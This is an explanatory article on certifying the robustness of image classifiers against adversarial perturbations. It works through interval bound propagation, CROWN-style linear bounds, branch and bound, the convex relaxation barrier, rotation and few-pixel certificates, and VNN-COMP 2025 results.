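# Certifying the robustness of image classifiers: methods, accuracy costs and limits

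## What a robustness certificate claims

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and they share a weakness that researchers described in 2013. Slight changes to the pixels, chosen to suit the network, can change the label while the picture looks the same to a person. Pictures altered this way are called adversarial examples. In the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda is labelled "gibbon" after faint noise is added. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) lists physical examples too, including spectacles and T-shirts that fool face recognition and patches that make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

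A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier's prediction on one image stays the same under every perturbation in a stated set, including perturbations that no existing attack would find. Certificates are an attempt to end a cycle in which developers trained networks on adversarial examples and attackers then found stronger attacks. Testing against known attacks cannot end this cycle, because the next attack may succeed where earlier ones failed.

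### The property and its margin

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes (aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck), with 10,000 reserved for testing. Each photograph has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of d = 3,072 numbers. The files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide them by 255, so they run from 0 to 1 and the smallest difference between two stored values is 1/255.

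A classifier for CIFAR-10 is then a function f from 3,072 numbers to ten scores, one per class. Its prediction F(x) is the class with the highest score. The classifier is locally robust at an image x, with radius ε, if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The images within ε of x form a ball around x. This ball is the perturbation set, the set of altered inputs that the certificate covers.

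It helps to restate the property with the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If c is the class predicted at x, the prediction holds at x′ as long as

f_c(x′) − max over i ≠ c of f_i(x′) > 0.

A verifier therefore computes the smallest value this expression takes anywhere in the ball, or a lower bound on that value. If the result is positive, the proof is complete. The certified radius is the radius of the ball for which this proof succeeds. It can never exceed the distance to the nearest image with a different prediction, and it is often much smaller.

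### What the accuracy figures mean

A certificate covers a single image, so researchers describe a whole classifier by running the check on a test set and reporting percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved the prediction robust at a stated radius. The definition requires correctness because a network that gave every image the same label would be perfectly robust. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which a given attack, or set of attacks, fails to cause an error.

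The quantity of real interest is a fourth one, true robust accuracy, the share of images that are correct and in fact robust. Usually nobody knows it. The other figures enclose it:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

The left inequality holds because only robust images can have a valid proof, so the certified images are a subset of the robust ones. The right inequality holds because no attack within the perturbation set can succeed on a robust image, so the robust images are a subset of those that survive the attack. The gap between the certified figure and the figure measured under attack is the share of images with neither a proof of robustness nor a successful attack.

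A network's certified accuracy can be far below its true robust accuracy because the verifier is imprecise. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) tested a small CIFAR-10 network on the first 100 test images, allowing an attacker to change one pixel to any colour. The network classified 70 of the images correctly. An exact verifier proved 61 of those robust, while a much faster verifier that uses approximate bounds proved none. The certified accuracy is therefore 61% or 0%, depending on the verifier. A low certified accuracy may mean a fragile network or a weak proof method, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone.

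Both of those verifiers are sound, so they never declare a non-robust input robust. The exact one is also complete, which means that, given enough time, it either proves an input robust or finds a counterexample. When an incomplete verifier fails to prove robustness, the image may or may not be robust. Complete verification can take a long time because the exact problem is NP-complete for general networks.

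Certificates also differ in how certain they are. A deterministic certificate is a proof, while a probabilistic one relies on random sampling and holds with a stated confidence, so a small share of probabilistic certificates may be false. Mangal and colleagues report that entry to a public leaderboard usually requires at least 99.9% confidence.

Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy over the whole population of images is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy against any attacker who stays within ε. The theorem assumes that images of different true classes always lie at least 2ε apart and that the true label never changes within ε of an image. Certified accuracy on a test set only estimates the population figure. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a 95% interval of about ±1.4 percentage points for 10,000 images and about ±14 points for 100.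 Researchers often run slow verifiers on only the first 100 test images, so small differences between their results mean little.

The same check can also run after deployment, when no true labels are available. The system accepts a prediction if the check succeeds, and abstains or calls a person if it fails. If an incoming picture passes at radius ε, any change of size up to ε that an attacker had already made did not affect the predicted label, though that label may still be wrong.

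### A certificate worked by hand

For a linear classifier the whole calculation fits on a few lines. Take an input with two values and two classes, and suppose the margin is a linear function with weights (3, −4) that equals 2 at the input in question. After a change δ = (δ₁, δ₂) the margin is

2 + 3δ₁ − 4δ₂.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, each value may move by up to ε independently. The attacker reduces the margin most by lowering the first value, whose weight is positive, and raising the second, whose weight is negative. This change, (−ε, +ε), reduces the margin by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The margin stays positive as long as ε < 2/7, or about 0.286.

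With the ℓ2 norm, the limit is on the Euclidean length of the attacker's change, which lowers the margin most when it points directly against the weight vector. The weight vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a change of length ε can lower the margin by at most 5ε. Since the margin starts at 2, the radius is 2/5. The change (−0.24, 0.32) has length exactly 0.4 and brings the margin to 2 − 0.72 − 1.28 = 0, so the bound is tight.

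In general, the radius is the margin divided by a norm of the weights. That norm is the sum of their absolute values for ℓ∞ balls and their ordinary length for ℓ2 balls. With more than two classes, each rival class has its own ratio, and the smallest ratio is the radius. The class with the smallest ratio need not have the second-highest score, since a lower-scoring class may have weights that let its score catch up faster as the input changes.

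The rule also shows why changes too small to see can harm image classifiers so much. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 weights, all of size a. Changing every pixel value by 8/255, about 3% of the range, shifts the margin by 3,072 × 8/255 × a, or roughly 96a, if all the changes push the margin in the same direction. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 shifts it by only a.

A deep network has no such formula. Its margin varies nonlinearly with the input, and the worst point in the ball could be anywhere. Most methods for deep networks still use the linear case, since many of them bound the network with linear functions and then do the calculation above.

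### Norm balls and how they compare

Researchers have to choose the perturbation set before they compute a certificate. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ radii are 2/255 and 8/255. For ℓ2, some papers report radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, while others report round numbers from 0.25 to 1.

These figures look comparable and are not. For any change δ to an image with d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞,

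and for CIFAR-10 √d is about 55.4. An ℓ2 ball of radius r therefore contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius r/55.4 and no larger one.

| ℓ2 radius | Largest ℓ∞ ball inside it |
|---|---|
| 36/255 (0.14) | 0.65/255 |
| 0.25 | 1.15/255 |
| 72/255 (0.28) | 1.30/255 |
| 108/255 (0.42) | 1.95/255 |
| 0.5 | 2.30/255 |
| 0.75 | 3.45/255 |
| 1.0 | 4.60/255 |

An ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 thus barely covers the smaller of the two usual ℓ∞ balls. Covering ℓ∞ 8/255 would take a radius of about 1.74, well above the usual range. Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 preserves even less. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 covers an ℓ2 ball of radius only 8/255, or about 0.03, which is less than a quarter of the smallest ℓ2 radius in the table. At the customary radii, a strong result in one norm therefore guarantees almost nothing in the other.

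Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, so the change has an ℓ2 size of √3, or about 1.73. Changing every value in the image by 8/255 has almost exactly the same ℓ2 size. None of the usual ℓ2 certificates covers the one-pixel change, and neither does any ℓ∞ certificate with a radius below 1.

The balls exclude many changes that wouldn't alter the label a person gives an image. Brightening an image evenly by a tenth of the range moves every value by 25.5/255, which is three times the larger ℓ∞ radius and gives an ℓ2 size of about 5.5. Rotating it by a few degrees can turn light pixels dark, and dark ones light, along any sharp edge. A sticker replaces a whole region. Enlarging the ball to include these changes doesn't work, because a ball that large also contains images of other classes, and no accurate classifier could be robust on it. The alternative is a perturbation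 set with a different shape.

### Certificates for rotations

A geometric certificate is defined by a range of a parameter, such as the angle of rotation, instead of by a distance. To rotate a digital image by an angle θ, a program traces each pixel of the new image back to a point in the old one. That point usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the values of the four nearest pixels. Each new pixel value is therefore a function of θ. As θ runs from −10° to 10°, the image traces a curve through a 3,072-dimensional space, and the certificate must prove that the prediction is the same everywhere on that curve.

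No standard verifier accepts a curve as its input. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, enclose it with straight lines. Their tool, Super-DeepG, refines an earlier one named DeepG, and the researchers, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to use this kind of check on networks that find the runway for a landing aircraft. For each pixel the tool works as follows:

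1. It samples a handful of angles, computes the pixel value at each, and fits the line that lies below all the samples with the smallest average gap. It fits another line above them.
2. Between samples the true value might still dip below the lower line, so the tool computes a Lipschitz constant for the gap, the fastest rate at which the gap can change with the angle.
3. It cuts the range of angles into short pieces. In a piece of width h, the gap can fall below its value at the midpoint by at most the Lipschitz constant times h/2. The tool takes the worst case over all pieces and shifts the line by that amount.

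The shifted lines are valid for every angle in the range. The tool passes them to CROWN, a verifier that propagates linear bounds through the network layer by layer and checks whether the margin stays positive.

On the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Super-DeepG and its predecessor DeepG both certified 65% accuracy for all rotations up to 10° either way, on a network with 74% clean accuracy. Super-DeepG took 1.9 seconds per image on a graphics card, and DeepG took about 2,390 seconds on an ordinary processor. Tight bounds mattered more than speed. A third tool, FGV, bounds each pixel with a plain interval instead of sloping lines, and on this network it levelled off at 23% however finely the researchers divided the range of rotations. On a different network, trained with FGV in mind, FGV and Super-DeepG both certified 63%.

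Dividing the range helps because a line approximates a short stretch of curve better than a long one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Super-DeepG certified 86% of images for rotations up to 30° using steps of 6°, and 98% using steps of 1°. With one parameter, the extra steps take little compute. Certifying rotation, shift and scale together would require a grid over all three, and the number of grid cells grows quickly as parameters are added.

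These certificates apply to a stored image that software rotates and resamples. They don't account for the new content at the edges and the different light that a camera also captures when it turns in front of a scene.

### Certificates for a few pixels

Few-pixel certificates cover arbitrary changes to at most t pixels. Researchers write this set of changes as an ℓ0 ball, since the ℓ0 "norm" counts how many entries differ. For a fixed choice of pixels, a standard verifier can bound the classifier's output by letting those pixels range from 0 to 1 and holding the others constant. But the certificate must cover every possible choice, and there are about 178 million ways to pick three pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

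In *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) use the fact that if a prediction survives arbitrary changes to a set of 50 pixels, it also survives changes to any three of them. It is therefore enough to check a collection of larger sets such that every possible triple falls inside at least one. Such a collection is called a covering design. In a small example, seven sets of three points cover all 21 pairs that can be formed from seven points. When the fast verifier cannot prove robustness for a large set, their tool, CoVerD, splits it into smaller ones. For sets of size t, the number of pixels that may change, it uses an exact solver, which makes the procedure complete.

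Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen later tightened the bounds in the fast verifier. In the linear example above, let both inputs be 0.6 in a range from 0 to 1, with weights (3, −4) and margin 2 as before. Lowering the first value to 0 reduces the margin by 1.8, and raising the second to 1 reduces it by 1.6. A verifier that lets both values change gets a total reduction of 3.4, which exceeds the margin, so it can't certify the prediction. But an attacker who may change only one value can reduce the margin by at most 1.8, so the prediction is safe. In general, if the attacker may change t values, the tighter bound adds only the t largest reductions. This made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster on its hardest test cases.

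On the first ten CIFAR-10 test images, with three pixels allowed to change, the improved tool proved five robust and found counterexamples for four. The network had already misclassified the remaining image. Each proof took between 25 minutes and two hours 40 minutes on eight graphics cards, while each counterexample took at most ten minutes. The answers are exact, but the method is too slow to be practical for all 10,000 test images, even with a small network like this one.

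### Are norm balls worth certifying?

Most certificates in the literature still concern ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls, and critics have long doubted their practical use. Mangal and colleagues describe two objections before answering them. The first is that the norm ball is too small, because real attackers don't stay within it and use stickers, odd angles, or any other image that works. The second is that it is also too large, because it includes changes that require control over every pixel value at once, which someone standing in front of a camera does not have.

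They answer that norm-ball robustness is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. A person cannot see the difference between an image and its neighbours in a small ball. If a classifier's answer changes within that ball, it is responding to something irrelevant to what the picture shows, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust it under larger changes. They add that no one knows how to define "looks the same to a person" in a form that a proof can use. A second network could measure similarity, but an attacker could fool it along with the classifier. They also point out that the methods carry over to other kinds of change. The rotation certificates above support this, because an interval of angles is a small ball in parameter space, and the certificates use a verifier that researchers built for norm balls.

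Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover rotation or shift, and that the word "guarantee" encourages users to drop other protections. They suggest that today's certificates may offer "more security theater than actual security". They also warn that certificates create a risk, because an attacker who can read the certified radius knows how far from the image to start searching.

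Mangal and colleagues argue that norm-ball robustness is necessary, and Cullen and colleagues argue that it is not sufficient. Both can be right, but the argument for necessity assumes that the changes one cares about include everything in the small ball. They do if one cares about every change that would leave a person's label the same, or if an attacker can edit the image file. A camera that may tilt by ten degrees or lose some light is a different case, because the ball consists mostly of fine-grained noise patterns that no lens or sensor would produce. A classifier could fail on those patterns and still do its job. Mangal and colleagues do cite findings that networks trained for norm-ball robustness tend to be more robust to other changes too. That is a reason to train them that way, but a certificate for the ball proves nothing about an image outside it.

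## Computing bounds for a given network

A deep network has no formula for its smallest margin, but its layers are simple enough to bound one at a time. In a ReLU network, each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds constants, and sets negative results to zero. In symbols,

z_k = W_k a_{k−1} + b_k and a_k = ReLU(z_k),

where a_0 is the image, W_k contains the weights of layer k, b_k contains its constants, and ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each entry of z_k is the input of one neuron, and the matching entry of a_k is that neuron's output. The last layer omits the ReLU and returns the class scores. Convolutional layers fit the same description, because a convolution is also a weighted sum.

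The smallest margin in the ball has to be positive, and a verifier can check this against one rival class at a time. For a CIFAR-10 image, there are nine minimisation problems. A proof needs a lower bound on each minimum, but testing an image from the ball gives only an upper bound. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example with a handwritten eight and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. A strong attack, run for 200 steps from ten random starting points, failed to change the label, but an exhaustive search found an image in the same ball that the network labels "two".

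A very small network is enough to show how the main methods compute one. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both range over [−1, 1], and two hidden neurons. Its margin is

m = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The true minimum of the margin is 0.5, reached at the corner (1, 1). If both neurons are positive, their outputs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, its output is at most 2. The margin therefore never falls below 0.5, so the prediction is robust.

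### Why the exact problem is hard

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof starts from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. Nobody has found an algorithm that solves all such formulas quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

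A short construction turns a formula of this kind into a robustness question. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true.

- For the clause "p or q or not r", add the neuron ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
- For each variable p, add the term ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1). It is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, and positive everywhere in between.

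Let the margin be the sum of all these terms. It equals the number of false clauses when every input value is 0 or 1, and it is positive at any other input, so it reaches zero exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole formula. The inputs fill an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every value is 0.5, so checking whether the margin reaches zero is an ordinary norm-ball verification problem. A verifier that could always solve this problem quickly could also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

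This result concerns the worst case, and many actual cases are much easier. In 2025, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, included 100 formulas encoded in a similar way, with up to 100 variables each. Three of the seven tools solved all of them, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Unless NP-complete problems turn out to be easy, the theorem rules out a method that is fast and exact on every network. Practical tools therefore start with bounds that are quick to compute and do more work only where these fail.

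### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, one layer after another. Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and constants b then maps them to

μ_new = Wμ + b and r_new = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values appear because the worst case pushes each input in whichever direction increases the sum, as the attacker did in the linear example of the previous section. The lower bound is μ_new − r_new and the upper bound is μ_new + r_new. The ReLU step is easier still. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the two ends of the interval gives the two ends of the output.

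In the running example, the network's inputs x₁ and x₂ each have centre 0 and radius 1. The hidden neurons receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The weights all have size 1, so both sums have centre 0 and radius 2. They therefore lie in [−2, 2], and the neurons' outputs lie in [0, 2]. This gives a lower bound on the margin of 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, and the proof fails because the bound is negative.

Both intervals are correct, and each neuron can output 2, but they cannot both do so for the same input. That would require x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ − x₂ = 2, so x₁ would have to be 2, which is outside its allowed range. Intervals bound each neuron separately and so lose the fact that both depend on the same inputs.

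The loss of precision builds up with depth. Suppose a layer maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂)/√2. Applying this layer twice returns the original point, so applying it ten times does too. But interval propagation multiplies the radius by √2 at each layer, so after ten layers the intervals are 32 times too wide.

Part of the loss is easy to avoid. Suppose the two class scores in the example are 2.5 + a₁ and 2a₁ + a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of the hidden neurons. Their difference is the margin above. If the scores are bounded separately, the first is at least 2.5 and the second at most 6, so the margin is at least −3.5. Subtracting the scores first and then bounding the difference raises the lower bound to −1.5. Gowal and colleagues do this by merging the last layer with the margin, which is possible because both are linear.

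Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but on ordinary networks its bounds are usually too loose to prove robustness. Gowal and colleagues made it useful by including the bounds in the training loss, so that training tightens them.

### Linear bounds and the backward pass

CROWN, the verifier that Cohen and colleagues used for rotations, tracks how neurons depend on the inputs by using linear functions instead of two numbers per neuron. Everett (2021) states the central result in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, which is that for every x in the ball, each network output lies between two linear functions of x. The minimum of a linear function over a ball has a formula, so once the lower function is known, the rest is the hand calculation from the previous section.

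The ReLU is the only part of the network that isn't linear. Suppose the verifier already has bounds l and u on the input z of a neuron. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and its output is z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and its output is 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, meaning that it behaves linearly over the whole ball. If l < 0 < u, it is unstable, and its output a satisfies

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

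On a graph of a against z, these three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The upper side joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. As a lower bound, a verifier may use any line αz with α between 0 and 1, since no such line rises above the curve.

CROWN then works backwards from the margin to the input:

1. It computes l and u for every hidden neuron.
2. It writes the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
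3. It replaces each output with a line in z. An output with a negative coefficient gets its upper line, because a larger output lowers the margin. An output with a positive coefficient gets its lower line.
4. It replaces each z with the weighted sum that defines it, which leaves a linear function of the previous layer's outputs.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until only the input is left, then minimises over the ball.

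In the running example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Both outputs have a coefficient of −1 in the margin, so both get this line:

m ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − (z₁ + z₂)/2.

Substituting z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ gives m ≥ 0.5 − x₁. The x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. This bound is smallest over the box at x₁ = 1, where it equals −0.5. That is better than −1.5, but it is still negative, so it does not prove robustness.

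Step 1 takes most of the computation. To get tight values of l and u for a hidden neuron, CROWN treats that neuron as the output and runs the backward pass from there. A deep network needs such a pass for the neurons in every layer. Tight values matter because the triangle has area |l|u/2, so wide intervals lead to loose lines in all later layers.

Several tools use other shapes to keep track of shared inputs. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, use zonotopes. A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms between −1 and 1, which neurons may share. The standard ReLU step for zonotopes also gives −0.5 on the running example. The tools nnenum and NNV use star sets, which add linear constraints on the shared terms.

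### Optimising the slopes

The lower slope α doesn't affect the running example, since both neurons got their upper lines. In most networks some neurons have positive coefficients, and then the choice matters. Take the same two inputs, let z = x₁ + x₂, and consider the margin

m = 0.5 + ReLU(z) − z/2.

The expression ReLU(z) − 0.5z + 0.5 equals 0.5 + |z|/2, so its minimum over z in [−2, 2] is 0.5. Replacing ReLU(z) with the lower line αz gives 0.5 + (α − 0.5)z, and the minimum of this over the same range is the certified lower bound. The bound is −0.5 for both α = 0 and α = 1. With α = 0.5 the z terms cancel, and the bound equals the true minimum of 0.5.

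CROWN sets each slope by a fixed rule, usually to 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area between the lines. α-CROWN instead improves the slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step search used to train networks. In the example, the bound for slope α is 0.5 − 2|α − 0.5|, so each step moves α towards 0.5. Kaulen and colleagues report that the method tunes the slopes for the intermediate bounds l and u together with those for the final margin.

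Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search for the best slopes can stop at any time without making the certificate unsound. This is a practical advantage over methods that must solve an optimisation problem completely before their answer is valid.

### Splitting neurons into cases

When the best available bound is still negative, the verifier can split the problem using branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron and considers separately the inputs that make the neuron active (z ≥ 0) and those that make it inactive (z ≤ 0). In each case the neuron is linear, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. The verifier bounds both cases, drops any with a positive bound, and splits the others on another neuron. It stops when no cases remain, when it finds a real input with a negative margin, or when time runs out.

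Here is the whole procedure on the running example, starting from the bound of −0.5:

- Case z₁ ≤ 0. The first neuron outputs 0, so m ≥ 2.5 − (z₂/2 + 1) = 1.5 − z₂/2. Since z₂ is at most 2, the bound is 0.5. This case is finished.
- Case z₁ ≥ 0. The first neuron outputs z₁, so m ≥ 1.5 − z₁ − z₂/2 = 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. At (1, 1) this is −0.5, so the verifier splits the second neuron too.
  - With z₂ ≤ 0, the margin is 2.5 − z₁, which is at least 0.5.
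  - With z₂ ≥ 0, the margin is 2.5 − z₁ − z₂ = 2.5 − 2x₁, which is also at least 0.5.

Three finished cases cover the whole box, and the smallest of their bounds is 0.5, the true minimum. The certificate is complete.

On the box [−r, r]² instead of [−1, 1]², intervals give a bound of 2.5 − 4r, linear bounds give 2.5 − 3r, and full splitting gives 2.5 − 2r. The certified radius is therefore smallest with intervals and largest with full splitting.

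| Method | Bound for r = 1 | Proves robustness for |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | r < 0.625 |
| Linear bounds | −0.5 | r < 0.83 |
| Splitting both neurons | 0.5 | r < 1.25 |

The network is the same in all three rows, yet the last method certifies a radius twice as large as the first.

In this example, each bound happened to be attained at an input that satisfies the condition for its case, but often it isn't. In the slope example above, the margin in the case z ≥ 0 is 0.5 + z/2. A backward pass that minimises this over the whole box returns −0.5, at the corner (−1, −1), where z is −2. The split did not improve the bound because the minimisation left out the condition z ≥ 0.

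β-CROWN brings the condition back with a multiplier. For inputs with z ≥ 0 and any number β ≥ 0, subtracting βz can only lower the margin. The minimum of 0.5 + z/2 − βz over the whole box is therefore a valid bound for the case. With β = 0.5 it equals 0.5. The method adds one such term for every split, adjusts all the β values by gradient ascent along with the slopes, and keeps the speed of the backward pass. A graphics card can process many cases in parallel.

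For ReLU networks this procedure is complete, because once a case has fixed every unstable neuron, the network is linear there and the best β values give the exact minimum. But the number of cases can double with every neuron, so fifty unstable neurons could produce 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵. The tools try to choose neurons whose splits raise the bound most, so they can close cases early.

A verifier may also split the inputs. Halving the range of x₁ raises the linear bound of the running example from −0.5 to about −0.17, because shorter ranges make the triangles smaller. Everett describes a refinement that runs the network on random samples and stops dividing any region whose bounds lie within the range of the sampled outputs. Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, but halving the range of every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image once would create 2³⁰⁷² regions. PyRAT therefore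 splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

The other route to an exact answer is a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming gives each unstable neuron a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, together with the constraints

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, and a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces a = z, and δ = 0 forces a = 0. If δ can take fractional values, these constraints give the triangle again. Gowal and colleagues checked their networks this way, with a limit of ten minutes per image. They counted an image as not robust if neither this solver nor a relaxed version settled it. Everett notes that the exact approach is often too slow for networks of a reasonable size. The leading tools still use it on small networks.

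### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Splitting takes a lot of computation, but better lines cannot close the gap in the running example. A solver that uses all three sides of both triangles at once and finds the exact minimum under those constraints still gets a margin of −0.5, the same as CROWN's. The minimum occurs at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where z₁ = z₂ = 1 and both outputs are 1.5. No choice of slopes or extra computing time can improve this bound while the relaxation treats each neuron separately.

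This happens because the triangle contains averages of points on the ReLU curve. An input of 1 with an output of 1.5 is an average of the point (2, 2), with weight three quarters, and the point (−2, 0), with weight one quarter. Each neuron can be averaged like this on its own, but averaging both at once would require z₁ and z₂ to each equal 2 with weight three quarters. They would then both equal 2 at the same time with weight at least one half, which is impossible because no input makes them both 2.

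Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that this limit applies to a large family of verifiers, including CROWN-style methods and many that had looked unrelated. All of them relax one neuron at a time, and none can give tighter bounds than the linear program that uses the full triangles. When the researchers solved that program on a range of networks, it improved on the bounds that take less computation, but a wide gap usually remained between what it could prove and what attacks could break. They called this gap the convex relaxation barrier. Faster solvers do not remove it, and a verifier can get past it only by splitting cases or using constraints that involve several neurons.

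In the running example, one such constraint is enough. The two outputs always satisfy a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2, and adding this inequality gives m ≥ 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 without splitting. Multi-neuron relaxations compute such inequalities for small groups of neurons. The computation gets harder as the group grows, because k neurons can be active or inactive in up to 2^k combinations. A large network also contains far too many groups to try them all.

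Cutting planes also tighten the relaxation. A cutting plane is an inequality that every real input satisfies but that removes part of the relaxed set. General-purpose solvers generate them routinely. GCP-CROWN, which Li (2023) presents in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, adds them to the backward pass, again with multipliers. For the cut a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2 and any γ ≥ 0, m + γ(a₁ + a₂ − 2) is a lower bound on m because the added term is never positive. With γ = 1, the outputs cancel, leaving a lower bound of exactly 0.5.

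A later method, BICCOS, derives new cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. If the search finds that a combination of active and inactive neurons contains no counterexample, a cut can exclude that combination elsewhere in the tree. NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University, similarly uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When it rules out a combination of neuron states, it records the combination as a clause and skips every later case that contains it.

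### How far the tools reach

The best public evidence on speed and scale comes from VNN-COMP. For the 2025 edition, research groups proposed benchmarks, each a set of networks and properties with time limits that could total at most six hours. Teams fixed their tools' settings before the organisers released the final test cases, and every tool ran on rented machines that cost the same. Most teams chose a machine with one 24 GB graphics card, while PyRAT, nnenum and SobolBox ran on a 64-processor machine without a graphics card. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100.

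α,β-CROWN, which combines all the methods above, scored 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600 on the 16 main benchmarks. NeuralSAT followed with 1,430.2, PyRAT with 1,228.4 and CORA with 987.2. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on linear bounds and branch and bound, run on graphics cards.

Verification has become much faster on the oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. When researchers first verified them, checking a single property took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025 α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

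Image classifiers are harder. The table gives the share of cases that the three highest-ranked tools solved on four image benchmarks, counting both proofs and counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Cases | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% | 56.0% | 43.0% |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% | 76.5% | 51.5% |
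| CIFAR-10, two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62.5% | 33.5% | 41.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% | no result | 77.8% |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes of slightly larger pictures. Both benchmarks use residual networks with 17 to 19 convolutional layers, close to the standard small image classifiers practitioners used. The time limit was 100 seconds per case for these two benchmarks and for the transformers. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 100 cases robust, found counterexamples for 29, and left 71 undecided. On TinyImageNet, it proved 137 robust, found counterexamples for 38, and left 25 undecided.

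These percentages are shares of a filtered test set, not certified accuracies. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the first three benchmarks in the table, removed every image that plain CROWN could already verify, to make the test harder. For the transformers it also removed images on which an attack succeeded. A tool would therefore solve a larger share of an unfiltered test set.

On CIFAR-100, Vanderbilt University's NNV reported 190 of the 200 cases as robust, more than any other tool. However, the method its team offers for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, and 19 of those answers counted as wrong once the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences in counterexamples.

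All these results date from July 2025. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the next edition's results for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon.

### Why some cases time out

A network's size alone does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about two thousand times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of the VGG-16 cases and fewer than two thirds of the transformer cases. Some of the VGG-16 cases allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most neurons stable, and the verifier loses no precision on stable neurons, however many there are.

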